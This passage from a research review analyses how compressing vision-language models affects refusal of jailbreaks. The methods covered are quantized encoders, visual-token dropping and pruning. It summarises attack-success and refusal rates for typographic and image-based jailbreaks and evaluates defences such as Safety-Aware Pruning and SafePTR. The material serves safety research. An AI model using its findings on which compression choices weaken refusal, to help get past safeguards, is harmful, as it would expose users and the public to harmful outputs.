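*The Rescue Effect* (2026) measured rounding errors block by block in a small version of CLIP with 8-bit weights and found that they accumulated with depth. LLaVA-1.5 takes its visual features from the second-to-last layer of a larger CLIP encoder, so its visual tokens would carry nearly all of any accumulated error.

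Compressing an encoder damages fine distinctions before broad ones. *The Undetected Damage of Quantization on Retrieval and How to Fix It* (2026) used two CLIP models to find the photographs that best match a written description. With 4-bit weights in both the image and text encoders, the five best matches stayed exactly the same for only 12% of descriptions in one model and 3% in the other. The test is demanding because many photographs match a description almost equally well, but it shows that compressing the encoders can change many close decisions.

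Quantization can also improve some results. *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable* (Bouguerra, Montoya and colleagues, 2025) tested ten CLIP-type models with 16 quantization methods. In nearly 40% of the runs with 8-bit weights and activations, calibration improved, meaning the model's confidence matched its accuracy more closely. Quantized models could also get better at handling noisy images and detecting inputs unlike those they were built to classify. But they were worse at handling changes of style or setting and relied more on misleading cues.

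The proposed explanation is that rounding noise drowns out weak, detailed features first, so the model depends more on strong, coarse ones. If this is right, a quantized encoder might still recognize a rifle but miss the small details that distinguish a real one from a toy. Many of the improvements also required further training after quantization, and calibration generally got worse without it.

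Compressing a whole vision-language model seems to make it less reliable as well as less accurate. *Evaluating the Impact of Post-Training Quantization on Reliable VQA with Multimodal LLMs* (Kurz, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025) found both effects when Qwen2-VL-7B and Idefics3-8B were rounded to fewer bits. At full precision, Idefics3 could answer 24% of questions while keeping its error rate at 1%, if it was allowed to skip the questions it was least sure about. That share fell to 16 to 18% at 4 bits and at most 7% at 3 bits. The experiment doesn't separate the encoder from the backbone, so either could be responsible.

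#### Social bias

Bias is one of the few safety-related properties that researchers have measured in quantized encoders. In *You Never Know*, Slyman, Kanneganti and colleagues (2024) compressed eight CLIP models with two 8-bit methods and one 4-bit method. They tested whether the models recognized people's occupations and other roles equally well across groups defined by apparent gender, age and skin tone, and whether image searches favoured some groups over others.

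Individual models were biased, but quantization didn't consistently increase or reduce the bias. A few changes were statistically significant, but the researchers ran dozens of tests without correcting for multiple comparisons and expected most of these changes to lose significance after a correction.

Results for text-only language models are less mixed, at least on some tests. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that stronger quantization consistently made models more likely to favour particular groups in written answers. When the same test used the models' probabilities instead, the effect was below 2%. So part of the contrast with CLIP may come from how researchers measure bias rather than from a difference between vision and language.

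#### Recognizing unsafe images

Bias results don't show whether a quantized encoder still recognizes weapons, drugs or violence. The closest measurement comes from *SafeVision* (2025), which introduces a guardrail model that checks whether images are safe. Rounding the guardrail's key-value cache to 4 bits slightly lowered its performance. But the cache is part of the language model, and the encoder's weights stayed at their original precision.

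Encoder errors would matter most in systems that use the encoder to decide whether to refuse. *Q-MLLM* (2025) describes a defence that classifies each image from a single encoder vector representing the whole image, and refuses immediately if the image seems toxic. It blocked 75.9% of attacks with toxic images on average. If compression made this vector less accurate, the system would miss some of these images and not trigger the refusal. The *Q-MLLM* results aren't evidence about compressed encoders, though, because the paper uses vector quantization to replace visual features with entries from a learned list, not to store weights with fewer bits.

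### Why weaker vision can raise or lower harmful answers

In a typographic jailbreak, the model has to read the request before it can fulfil it. A simple model of attack success is therefore

attack success = r × c

where r is the chance that the model reads the text and c is the chance that it complies once it has read it. The refusal rate is r × (1 − c), if the model refuses every request that it reads but doesn't fulfil.

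The numbers in this table are illustrative, not measurements:

| Situation | Reads the text | Complies once read | Harmful answers | Refusals | Not read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before compression | 90% | 50% | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| Reading gets worse | 70% | 50% | 35% | 35% | 30% |
| Refusal gets weaker | 90% | 60% | 54% | 36% | 10% |
| Both | 70% | 60% | 42% | 28% | 30% |

Harmful answers fall from 45% to 35% when the model gets worse at reading requests, but rise to 54% when its refusal weakens. The refusal rate is almost the same in both cases (35% and 36%), so it doesn't show which change occurred. If both occur together, harmful answers fall slightly, even though the model has become more willing to help with every request it can read.

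Results on TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs, give some evidence of how much compression damages reading. When Elluru and colleagues compressed the encoder and projector of LLaVA-1.5-7B but left the backbone alone, accuracy fell from 47.9% to 45.6% with 4-bit rounding and to 42.0% with 50% Wanda pruning, relative losses of about 5% and 12%. If the chance of reading a typographic request also fell by 5%, from 90% to 85.5%, compliance with the requests the model read would only have to rise from 50% to 52.6% for attacks to succeed as often as before.

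The loss may be even smaller for typographic jailbreaks, because their large letters are easier to read than the signs and packaging in TextVQA. A 4-bit encoder therefore probably won't cause enough misreading to protect much against these attacks, and any effect it has on whether the model complies could easily matter more.

The simple model leaves out several things:

- **Partial reading.** A model may catch the topic of a request but miss an important word, and then give a harmful answer to a slightly different question.
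- **Dependence between r and c.** Requests that are easy to read may also be easy to recognize as harmful. Compressing the encoder can change compliance too, because unfamiliar visual tokens can weaken refusal even when the image is harmless.
- **Other answers.** A model can refuse text it hasn't read, guess the request from the accompanying prompt, or produce nonsense.

When the photograph is harmful and the question is neutral, poor recognition can instead remove the model's reason to refuse. Suppose a model recognizes the danger in 90 of 100 photographs, refuses 63 of those and gives harmful answers to the other 27. If it recognizes the danger in only 70 after compression and refuses the same proportion of them, it refuses 49, which is 14 fewer than before.

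The outcome for the other 20 photographs depends on what the model can still recognize. If it can no longer identify the object, its answers may be too vague to help anyone, which would lower the total number of harmful answers from 27 to 21. If it can still identify the object but no longer recognizes the danger, all 20 could get harmful answers, which would raise the total to 41. These numbers are also illustrative, and they leave out the ten photographs in which the model never recognized the danger. The direction of the effect depends on whether compression damages the signal of danger more than the details needed for a useful answer.

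Neither calculation applies to harmful text with an ordinary photograph, because the request doesn't pass through the encoder.

### Separating misreading from refusal

Researchers can estimate r and c separately if they record which inputs a model misunderstood. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this for 16 uncompressed models in *MMJailBench*. They combined 272 harmful aims with six ways of wording the request, five kinds of accompanying image and two ways of delivering the instructions (as typed text or inside an image), which gave 16,320 inputs per model. GPT-5 rated the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5, and a rating of 4 or 5 counted as a successful attack.

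GPT-5 also marked answers in which the model had misread the instructions, misunderstood their aim or responded with something irrelevant. The conditional attack success rate leaves these cases out:

conditional rate = successful attacks / (all inputs − misunderstood inputs)

In the illustrative table above, this rate would be 50% before compression and would stay at 50% if only reading got worse (35 / 70). It would rise to 60% if refusal got weaker (54 / 90), so it comes close to measuring compliance alone.

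These are the averages across the 16 models:

| Instructions | Misunderstood | Attack success | Conditional attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed text | 0.37% | 50.70% | 50.89% |
| Text in an image | 4.14% | 40.59% | 42.34% |

Putting the instructions in an image lowered attack success by about ten percentage points. Most of that drop remains after excluding the inputs the models misunderstood, so misreading explains only about 15% of it. The models mostly read the text and still gave fewer harmful answers. The answers that weren't harmful include safety warnings and general discussion as well as refusals, so subtracting the attack success rate on understood inputs from 100% doesn't give a refusal rate.

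This doesn't necessarily contradict the older FigStep results, in which typographic requests succeeded much more often than plain text, because the models and the wording of the requests differ. Wang and colleagues used jailbreak wording in their typed instructions too, which raised attack success for text. The effect of the image also varied between models. Switching between typed text and text in an image changed attack success by 50.5 points in LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, but by only 0.8 points in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

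The benchmark's results suggest another way that worse vision might reduce harmful answers. In a separate comparison, attack success was 34.8% without an image and 47.7% with a picture of an authorization document, which made the request look legitimate. Blank, noisy and nature images raised it by at most 2.2 points. An encoder that could no longer recognise the document might therefore lower attack success without improving the model's judgement.

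The conditional rate would suit a test of compression, which Wang and colleagues didn't run. However, a compressed model may still understand the easy inputs but not the hard ones, so the rates before and after compression could cover different sets of requests. Comparing only the inputs that both versions understood would avoid this.

### Projectors with a small, fixed number of tokens

A "compressed projector" usually means a design such as the Q-Former, which passes a small, fixed number of tokens to the backbone, rather than a projector with rounded or pruned weights. In *The Security Threat of Compressed Projectors in Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025) compared Q-Formers with LLaVA's projector, a simple multilayer network (MLP), on images with small, deliberately harmful changes. They optimized the changes to disrupt the output of either the encoder or the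 projector, then measured accuracy on ordinary questions about the images.

| Model | Projector and tokens | Original images | Changes aimed at encoder | Changes aimed at projector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | MLP, 576 | 77.3 | 69.3 | 71.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, tokens averaged | MLP, 36 | 73.1 | 66.7 | 67.3 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | Q-Former, 32 | 75.5 | 44.9 | 41.5 |
| InstructBLIP-XXL | Q-Former, 32 | 71.9 | 43.6 | 31.0 |

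The models with Q-Formers lost far more accuracy. The researchers conclude that the weakness comes from the Q-Former's design rather than from having few tokens, because LLaVA remained robust when they averaged neighbouring tokens until only 36 were left. They recommend an MLP with averaged tokens when security and speed both matter.

The Q-Former probably doesn't fully explain InstructBLIP's losses. InstructBLIP also differs from LLaVA in its encoder and training, and it lost about 30 points even when the changes targeted only the encoder. The projector results are better evidence that the Q-Former contributes. Targeting the projector instead of the encoder did more damage in both InstructBLIP models, by 3 points in one and 13 in the other, but less damage in LLaVA.

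All these scores count wrong answers to harmless questions. A model that misidentifies a perturbed photograph might also miss a danger in it, or it might fail to read a request written as text in an image and give no useful answer. Zhang and colleagues' results show a weakness in how some projectors transmit images, but not whether it leads to more harmful answers.

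## What happens to safety when fewer visual tokens reach the backbone?

Dropping three-quarters of LLaVA-1.5-7B's visual tokens makes harmful answers more common when the method keeps the tokens it rates as most important, but not when it drops tokens at random. Results are more mixed for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a newer model, where one popular method eliminated refusals on a typographic benchmark and more than tripled them on another. Most of these experiments leave the weights unchanged, so the change in behaviour comes from which visual tokens the backbone can still use.

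### How the methods choose tokens

*An Image is Worth 1/2 Tokens After Layer 2* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) introduced FastV, the best-known method for dropping visual tokens. The backbone processes every token up to an early layer, usually the second. FastV then ranks the visual tokens by the attention they receive from other tokens and drops the lowest-ranked. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, dropping half the visual tokens cut computation by 45% and left captioning and question-answering scores about the same.

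Text-guided methods instead keep the visual tokens most relevant to the user's question, while vision-centric methods keep those that stand out within the image. Learned-query models, like the Q-Former, use trained vectors called queries to condense the whole image into a few tokens rather than selecting from existing ones.

### Selective dropping raises attack success

Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Token-Pruning-Induced Vulnerabilities in VLMs*, compared eight of these methods with LLaVA-1.5-7B and with random dropping. The attack success rates below are averages over MM-SafetyBench, FigStep and JailBreakV. General ability is the average score on four ordinary benchmarks.

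| Method | Type | Tokens removed | Attack success | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% | 54.0% | 64.5 |
| Random | – | 75% | 52.7% | 63.0 |
| TRIM | Text-guided | 75% | 62.3% | 63.8 |
| FitPrune | Text-guided | 75% | 63.1% | 64.3 |
| SparseVLM | Text-guided | 75% | 62.7% | 61.8 |
| HiPrune | Vision-centric | 75% | 59.8% | 63.3 |
| PruMerge | Vision-centric | 75% | 61.9% | 61.1 |
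| FasterVLM | Vision-centric | 75% | 63.2% | 64.3 |
| MQT-LLaVA | Learned queries | 99.3% | 46.8% | 57.5 |
| LLaVA-Mini | Learned queries | 99.8% | 32.0% | 64.6 |

All six selection methods raised attack success by 6 to 9 points. Randomly dropping tokens lowered it by about one point, so fewer tokens can't be the cause by itself. General ability barely changed under some methods. It fell by only 0.2 points with FasterVLM, so a developer who checked only ordinary benchmarks would have missed the rise in attack success.

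Attack success rose more when more of the harm was in the image. Across the five selection methods with separate results for each benchmark, it rose by 6.5 to 12.7 points on MM-SafetyBench and 5.6 to 11.4 on FigStep, but by 1.8 to 7.9 on JailBreakV. JailBreakV puts most of the harm in the text, which these methods do not change. Its percentages are consistent with a sample of about 280 inputs, so the smallest increase is roughly five answers.

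Some responses counted as successful attacks are not very harmful. In one example from the paper, the image shows a military vehicle and the prompt asks for the steps of the activity shown. The TRIM-pruned model answered with the generic stages of product development, such as research, design and prototyping. Wang and colleagues count this as a jailbreak. The model did comply, but its answer would hardly help anyone build a weapon.

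Removing far more tokens eventually lowers attack success. On MM-SafetyBench, the attack success rate was 59.4% with no tokens dropped, 60.1% after randomly dropping half, 55.6% after dropping 80%, 43.7% after dropping 95% and 34.9% after dropping 99%. At 99%, only about six tokens remain, too few to show much of the picture. The rate probably falls because information is lost, as when a damaged encoder can no longer read a typographic jailbreak.

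Lost information can also hide harm that a model should report. *Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models* (2025) describes how video models compress each frame into fewer tokens to stay within a limit, which can weaken the traces of a harmful scene so much that the model fails to mention it. *AnchorKV* (2026) reports that dropping tokens from the key-value cache also weakens safety at high compression.

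### One token isn't necessarily safer than 576

MQT-LLaVA and LLaVA-Mini gave fewer harmful answers than LLaVA-1.5, although MQT-LLaVA passes only four visual tokens to the backbone and LLaVA-Mini only one. Wang and colleagues credit the learned queries, which blend harmful and harmless parts of the image. But both models were trained separately from LLaVA-1.5, so compression isn't the only difference.

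For MQT-LLaVA, some of the improvement may come from lost detail. Hu, Dou and colleagues (2024), in *Matryoshka Query Transformer for Large Vision-Language Models*, trained it to work with any even number of visual tokens from 2 to 256. Its average score on 11 ordinary benchmarks is 59.4 with 256 tokens, about the same as LLaVA-1.5's, but only 50.8 with four. Researchers could use this design for a much cleaner safety test by running the same weights with 256 tokens and with four, since any difference in refusal would have to come from the number of tokens.

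Lost detail doesn't explain LLaVA-Mini's result, because its general ability matches LLaVA-1.5's. *LLaVA-Mini* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) adds four layers before the backbone, where the text tokens absorb information from all 576 visual tokens. The backbone then receives these text tokens and one visual token. Without the added layers, a one-token version scored 72.4 instead of 77.6 on a standard question-answering test. Calling the system "99.8% compressed" is therefore a bit misleading, because much of the image information reaches the backbone through the text tokens.

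That route might help the model refuse. If images weaken refusal by moving the backbone's state away from the region it learned from text, sending the picture through text tokens could reduce the shift. A different backbone could also explain the gap. The LLaVA-Mini paper describes a Vicuna-7B version, but the model it links for download uses Llama-3.1-8B. If Wang and colleagues tested the downloadable version, differences in safety training could explain much of the gap.

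### The attention-concentration explanation

Wang and colleagues propose that background tokens dilute harmful ones. At each step, the backbone divides a fixed amount of attention among the available tokens. Selection methods mostly drop the background and keep the prominent objects, which are often the harmful part of a harmful image. The attention that went to the background then moves to the remaining tokens.

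Let S be the total attention weight on harmful visual tokens and N the weight on harmless ones, before the model scales them to add up to 1. The harmful share is

ρ = S / (S + N)

Suppose S is 2 and N is 8, so the harmful share is 0.2. If a selection method keeps all the harmful tokens but cuts N to 2, the share rises to 2 / 4 = 0.5. If random dropping removes 75% of both, S becomes 0.5 and N becomes 2, and the share is still 0.5 / 2.5 = 0.2. This would explain why random dropping hardly changed attack success.

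The formula leaves out the text tokens, which also receive attention. With a text weight of 10, the harmful share of all attention in this example rises from 2 / 20, or 10%, to 2 / 14, or about 14%. With a text weight of 90, it rises only from 2.0% to 2.1%. The second case may be closer to the truth in deep layers. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the system prompt (the fixed instructions at the start of the input) received 85% of the attention after the second layer, according to the FastV paper. Visual tokens received a larger share in the first two layers. Including text doesn't change the direction of the effect, but the increase could be much smaller than the rise from 0.2 to 0.5.

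To measure concentration, Wang and colleagues calculated the entropy of the attention on visual tokens:

H = −Σ αᵢ log αᵢ

where αᵢ is the share of visual attention on token i. The entropy is high when attention is spread out and low when a few tokens get most of it. It was 3.39 with all tokens, 3.20 after random dropping and 2.21 to 2.79 with the six selection methods. The selection methods also had higher attack success, which fits the explanation. Among those six, though, the relationship is loose. FasterVLM had the highest attack success but the second-highest entropy.

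### Spreading the attention out again

A better test is to change the concentration of attention directly. Wang and colleagues took the TRIM-pruned model and divided its attention scores for visual tokens by a temperature, τ, before converting them into shares. Higher temperatures spread attention more evenly. For example, two tokens with scores of 2 and 0 get 88% and 12% of the attention at τ = 1, but 73% and 27% at τ = 2.

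Lowering τ from 1.9 to the normal setting of 1.0 reduced the entropy from about 2.8 to 2.3 and raised attack success on MM-SafetyBench from 58% to 65%. The set of tokens stayed the same throughout, so concentration itself affected the answers.

The experiment still provides only partial support. Accuracy on a science question-answering test ranged from 60% to 69% across the temperatures, compared with TRIM's normal 69.5%. Flattening the attention therefore seems to have made the model somewhat less capable, which could also have reduced harmful answers. Flattening also shifts attention away from every prominent token, harmful or not, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of harmful content.

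The paper also reports a second experiment that removed the foreground and background separately. Removing the foreground lowered attack success from 59.4% to 50.0%, while removing the background raised it to 65.9%. The background result is probably the TRIM result under another name, since its attack success and accuracy both match TRIM's to two decimal places, so it adds little new evidence about the background.

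### Safety-Aware Pruning

If concentrated attention causes the problem, redistributing it should help. Wang and colleagues built a repair called Safety-Aware Pruning, which works on top of an existing selection method:

1. It scores each remaining visual token by how much attention the user's text pays to it and how far it points from a "safe" direction, taken from the model's internal state on an instruction to answer safely. The ten highest-scoring tokens become the suspected harmful ones.
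2. It swaps the lowest-ranked 10% of the kept tokens for randomly chosen dropped ones. With 144 tokens left, that is about 14.
3. It takes 60% of the attention from each suspected token and divides it among the restored tokens. A suspected token with 20% of the attention keeps 8%, and the other 12% goes to the restored ones.

The average attack success rates fell below the uncompressed model's 54.0% for all five selection methods tested:

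| Selection method | Attack success alone | With Safety-Aware Pruning | Change in general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRIM | 62.3% | 50.2% | −0.4 |
| HiPrune | 59.8% | 48.6% | +1.0 |
| PruMerge | 61.9% | 44.8% | +0.1 |
| FasterVLM | 63.2% | 47.6% | −0.3 |
| FitPrune | 63.1% | 48.6% | −1.4 |

The repair also adds little latency. With TRIM, it raised latency from 55.9 to 57.2 milliseconds, compared with 94.3 for the uncompressed model. LLaVAGuard, a separate safety filter, gave similar protection but took 160.1 milliseconds.

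Redistributing attention accounted for most of the improvement. On MM-SafetyBench, restoring tokens alone lowered TRIM's attack success only from 65.9% to 63.9%, while redistributing attention alone lowered it to 53.6%. Doing both lowered it to 52.8%. This weakens the idea that the missing background is the main problem, though the method restores only about 14 tokens. Because the repaired models did better than the uncompressed one, Safety-Aware Pruning looks more like a general defence than a way to undo damage from dropping tokens.

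Redistributing attention only in the deeper half of the backbone lowered attack success to 56.2%, compared with 60.7% when only the shallower half was changed. Visual attention in deep layers evidently still matters, even if it is a small share of the total.

The paper's headline reduction of "up to 62%" comes from a version that also treats the user's text tokens. With FasterVLM, that version lowered attack success on MM-SafetyBench from 72.0% to 10.3%, a fall of 62 percentage points. The version that treats only visual tokens lowered it to 54.6%. The comparison covers only harmful inputs, so it doesn't show whether the stronger version also refuses more harmless requests.

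### Removing tokens can also increase refusal

Gu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Token Compression Enhances Robustness of MLLMs*, reached almost the opposite conclusion from Wang and colleagues. They argue that some visual tokens are so unlike text that they disrupt the backbone's safety training, and that removing these tokens should restore refusal.

OOD-VTP defines a visual token's distance from the text using attention from the second half of the text tokens, which have had the most opportunity to absorb information from the image. A visual token counts as distant if none of these text tokens attends to it much. The method drops the most distant visual tokens, usually 75% of the total, at a chosen layer.

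The researchers tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on three benchmarks. SafeBench is the FigStep set of typographic jailbreaks under another name. HADES has 750 harmful pairs of images and text, and each image combines written words, a generated harmful picture and a part optimized to provoke compliance. These are the refusal rates, measured by searching for refusal phrases:

| Method | FigStep (SafeBench) | HADES | MM-SafetyBench | Average |
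|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reduction | 19.0% | 8.5% | 33.7% | 20.4% |
| FastV | 0.0% | 29.8% | 38.2% | 22.7% |
| PDrop | 4.5% | 20.2% | 38.6% | 21.1% |
| Average pooling | 16.3% | 8.1% | 34.9% | 19.8% |
| VTW | 5.3% | 26.4% | 33.8% | 21.8% |
| OOD-VTP | 31.5% | 30.0% | 39.5% | 33.7% |

OOD-VTP raised the average by 13 points. The other methods barely changed it, because large increases and decreases on different tests offset each other. FastV eliminated refusals of typographic jailbreaks but raised refusals on HADES by 21 points. PDrop and VTW also reduced refusals of typographic jailbreaks and raised them on HADES.

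A search for phrases can miss refusals, so Gu and colleagues also had GPT-5 mini judge the answers. It gave a separate score to answers showing that the model hadn't understood the request, so those didn't count as refusals. GPT-5 mini found many more refusals on HADES than the phrase search did, but refusal rates changed in the same direction with both methods. With FastV, the rate GPT-5 mini found rose from 60.8% to 72.6% on HADES and fell from 20.3% to 3.5% on FigStep. For OOD-VTP, the average refusal rate rose from 40.0% to 50.1%.

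Poorer reading doesn't explain why FastV refused so much less. Its score on OCRBench, a test of reading text in images, fell from 861 to 799 out of 1,000, while OOD-VTP's fell further, to 753. Misreading could still account for some of the lost refusals on FigStep.

Moving FastV from its usual early layer to layers 13 to 17 raised its refusal rate on FigStep from zero to 29.5%, close to OOD-VTP's 32.5% in the same comparison. Both methods drop visual tokens that receive little attention, so the layer at which they do so seems to matter much more than the elaborate distance measure. That measure did help more when the methods dropped 75% of the tokens than when they dropped 25% or 50%.

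The best layer also depends on the benchmark. On a separate 30% of the data, dropping tokens worked best at layer 13 for FigStep, layer 11 for MM-SafetyBench and layer 2 for HADES. This fits FastV's mixed results, because FastV drops tokens at an early layer, which suits HADES but not FigStep. A developer can't choose a different layer for each kind of attack, so results from one fixed layer are more realistic. With the layer fixed at 14, refusal still rose from 19.0% to 30.5% on FigStep, but only from 33.7% to 35.6% on MM-SafetyBench.

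LLaVA-OneVision-7B also refused more often with OOD-VTP. Its average refusal rate rose from 15.5% to 24.4%, with the best results at layers 3 to 5, so no single layer is a safe choice for all models. For Qwen, the gain came with a trade-off in reading. Dropping only 25% of the tokens kept its OCRBench score at 855 but raised its refusal rate on FigStep less, to 25.5%.

### Removing harmful tokens and then restoring the rest

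A third method, *SafePTR* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), removes tokens for only two layers. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, it compared each token with an instruction to answer safely and to apologize if the content is harmful. At layers 7 and 8, it removed the 10% of tokens furthest from that instruction, choosing separately among visual and text tokens. A parallel copy of the computation kept all the tokens, and the method used it to restore harmless information in later layers.

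| Version | FigStep attack success | MM-SafetyBench attack success | MM-Vet (general ability) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 51.0% | 52.3% | 30.3 |
| Removal only | 3.8% | 3.1% | 24.5 |
| Removal and restoration | 1.6% | 1.3% | 32.3 |

Restoration recovered the model's general ability without bringing the harmful answers back. But SafePTR is a defence and doesn't make the model faster. It took 3.67 seconds per input, compared with 3.52 for the original model.

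Chen and colleagues attribute jailbreaks to less than 1% of tokens, but their own results don't fit this well. Removing the most distant 2.5% of tokens lowered attack success on FigStep only to 39.4%, while removing 5% lowered it to 4.2%. If so few tokens were responsible, removing 2.5% should have stopped most of the attacks, unless the distance measure often picks the wrong tokens.

The safety instruction may also explain part of SafePTR's effect. In SafePTR's equations, the instruction passes through the backbone with the image and the user's text, so it may be able to influence other tokens. In the same comparison, AdaShield, a defence that only adds a safety prompt, lowered attack success on FigStep from 51.0% to 13.0%. The further fall from 13.0% to 1.6% with SafePTR is therefore a better guide to what removing tokens adds, though the two instructions may not be equally effective.

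### How far the results fit together

| Method | Model | Tokens removed | Where | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six selection methods | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Those rated least important | Varies | Attack success up 6 to 9 points |
| FastV | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Least attended | Early layer | Refusal down 19 points on FigStep, up 21 on HADES |
| FastV, moved | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Least attended | Layers 13 to 17 | Refusal up about 10 points on FigStep |
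| OOD-VTP | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Least attended by the later text | Layers 2 to 13, chosen per benchmark | Refusal up 13 points on average |
| SafePTR | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Furthest from a safety instruction | Layers 7 and 8, then restored | Attack success down about 49 points on FigStep |

The studies disagree less than their titles suggest. On typographic jailbreaks, Wang and colleagues found more harmful answers with ordinary selection methods, and Gu and colleagues found fewer refusals with all four ordinary methods they tested on Qwen. One of those four, average pooling, lowered the refusal rate by less than three points. The clearest exceptions are methods designed to improve safety, and FastV after the researchers moved it to a deeper layer.

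The depth at which visual tokens are removed probably matters because the backbone extracts information from the image in its early layers. When Zhang and colleagues removed all visual tokens from the first few layers of LLaVA-1.5, the model lost its visual understanding completely. Removing them from late layers had little effect, because the text tokens already carried the relevant visual information. Qwen2.5-VL may therefore have processed a typographic request by layer 13, in which case removing the visual tokens there would not erase the request's meaning. In one of Gu and colleagues' examples, the model lost 75% of its visual tokens but still identified the request and refused it, explaining that counterfeiting certificates is illegal.

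This could also explain why dropping tokens that receive little attention can have opposite effects. At an early layer, those tokens may be mostly background, and losing them concentrates attention on the harmful words. At a middle layer, they may include the harmful words themselves, because the text tokens already carry that information. In another example from Gu and colleagues, OOD-VTP removed more of the tokens covering harmful writing than FastV did at the same layer, but a few examples can't establish that this happens generally. Earlier removal may affect HADES because part of each image is meant to provoke compliance, and dropping tokens early could disrupt that part before it influences the text tokens.

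Some of the disagreement may come from scoring. Wang and colleagues count harmful answers, while Gu and colleagues count refusals, and both can rise at once. Suppose a model refuses 20 of 100 requests, answers 50 harmfully and gives vague or irrelevant answers to the other 30. If dropping tokens raises refusals to 30 and harmful answers to 60, the model becomes less safe by Wang and colleagues' measure and safer by Gu and colleagues'. The two teams also used different models, and neither tested the other's method on the same model with the same scoring.

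Random token dropping is the most useful baseline for future comparisons because it separates the effect of having fewer tokens from the effect of choosing which ones to keep. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, removing 75% of visual tokens at random lowered attack success on FigStep only from 51.6% to 50.0%. The large letters in these images apparently remain readable after most tokens are removed, so developers can't count on moderate token reduction to block typographic jailbreaks by making them unreadable.

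Token reduction can also introduce weaknesses that the full model doesn't have. *Less Is More -- Until It Breaks* (2026) found that small changes to an image did more damage as the model kept fewer tokens, although the test used harmless questions about objects. *Still There, No Longer Seen* (2026) describes image perturbations that cause errors only after token reduction, so developers have to test the compressed model itself.

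## Has anyone compared the two directly, and what would a fair test need?

No published experiment appears to have compressed the image encoder alone and the language backbone alone in the same model and then measured refusal. Elluru and colleagues come closest. They tested models with compressed encoders and projectors on ordinary visual questions, and separately measured how often compressed models refuse harmful requests. But the two tests used different models, and the refusal test does not seem to include a model with only the encoder compressed.

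### Compressing the encoder and projector together

For the first half, the researchers compressed the encoder and the projector (or Q-Former) of BLIP-VQA and LLaVA-1.5-7B and left the language backbone alone. They used either 4-bit rounding or Wanda pruning at 50%. These are the percentages of correct answers on three question-answering tests:

| Model | Compression | TextVQA | ScienceQA | GQA |
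|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-VQA | None | 28.5 | 56.5 | 47.5 |
| BLIP-VQA | 4-bit | 26.7 | 54.3 | 45.2 |
| BLIP-VQA | Wanda, 50% | 22.7 | 51.1 | 40.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | None | 47.9 | 59.9 | 54.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 4-bit | 45.6 | 56.5 | 51.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Wanda, 50% | 42.0 | 52.2 | 47.5 |

LLaVA lost an average of 2.7 points with rounding and 6.7 with pruning.

To see what had changed inside the models, they used 672 questions about the color or relative size of objects, each paired with two images that have different answers. They swapped activations between the two images, one component at a time, and ranked the components by how much each swap affected the answer. In LLaVA, about 22 of the 25 most influential components were the same after either pruning or rounding. Of the 25 least influential, about 15 were the same after pruning but only about 5 after rounding.

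Elluru and colleagues conclude that pruning mostly keeps the model's existing circuits, while rounding makes it use new pathways. Yet pruning reduced accuracy more than twice as much as rounding did, so a similar circuit doesn't guarantee similar answers. They explain this by saying that pruning keeps the same internal features but weakens them or changes their direction. In LLaVA, features shared by the original and compressed versions had an average cosine similarity of 0.73 after rounding and 0.47 after pruning. This evidence is indirect because it comes from a summary vector in the encoder's last layer, whereas LLaVA-1.5's visual tokens come from the patch vectors one layer earlier.

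They also compressed the encoder alone and the projector alone. The circuits and internal features changed in much the same way, but they report no accuracy for these versions. With only the projector at 4 bits, the overlap between the most influential components before and after compression was 0.55 (1 would mean identical lists). With both parts at 4 bits, it was 0.80. Compressing the encoder as well shouldn't restore the original ranking, so differences of this size are probably partly noise.

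### Refusals on VLMSafe-420

The second half tests a larger model, LLaVA-1.6-13B, on VLMSafe-420, whose pairs of harmful and harmless inputs span 38 categories. In the 226 text pairs, the image stays the same and the question changes. For example, a question about how to hurt someone with the items in the picture is paired with a question about what the items are. In the 150 image pairs, the question stays the same and the image changes. Each of the 44 typographic pairs has one image with a harmful request written in it and one harmless image.

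| Compression | Coherent refusal | Compliance | Incoherent output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% | 61.0% | 0.0% |
| NF4, 4-bit | 33.9% | 64.2% | 1.9% |
| Wanda, 10% | 37.0% | 61.6% | 1.4% |
| Wanda, 20% | 35.6% | 62.3% | 2.1% |
| Wanda, 30% | 31.7% | 64.4% | 3.8% |
| Wanda, 50% | 22.0% | 56.1% | 22.0% |

Refusal falls steadily up to 30% pruning and changes sharply only at 50%, the only setting where compliance falls below the original 61.0%.

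Many image pairs ask only for a description, such as what object is leaning against a wall, when the object is a weapon. Naming the weapon counts as compliance, though it isn't much of a safety failure. Elluru and colleagues acknowledge that these pairs explain the low refusal rate before compression. This is consistent with Li and colleagues' search for safety neurons, in which nine of ten models refused fewer than 26% of harmless questions that came with a harmful picture. If LLaVA-1.6 refused none of the 150 image inputs, its 39.0% overall refusal rate would mean that it refused about 61% of the other 270. The NF4 rate would be about 53% by the same calculation.

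The scoring rule in the paper's appendix also changes how to read the 50% row. It counts an answer as incoherent only if it is also a refusal, and counts everything else except coherent refusals as compliance. If the researchers applied the rule as written, the pruned model produced refusal-like text for 44% of inputs, up from 39%, but half of that text made no sense. A search for refusal phrases could therefore have recorded an improvement. Some answers counted as compliance may also have been incoherent.

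### Which parts did the refusal tests compress?

Elluru and colleagues don't specify which parts they compressed for these results. They almost certainly compressed the backbone in the NF4 version, because they describe that version as a reduction of about 75%. Going from 16 bits to 4 saves that much only if nearly all the weights are compressed, and the encoder and projector hold less than 3% of the weights in a 13-billion-parameter LLaVA.

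A further experiment is more specific. The researchers ranked components by their apparent importance for refusal and pruned different groups of them at 50%:

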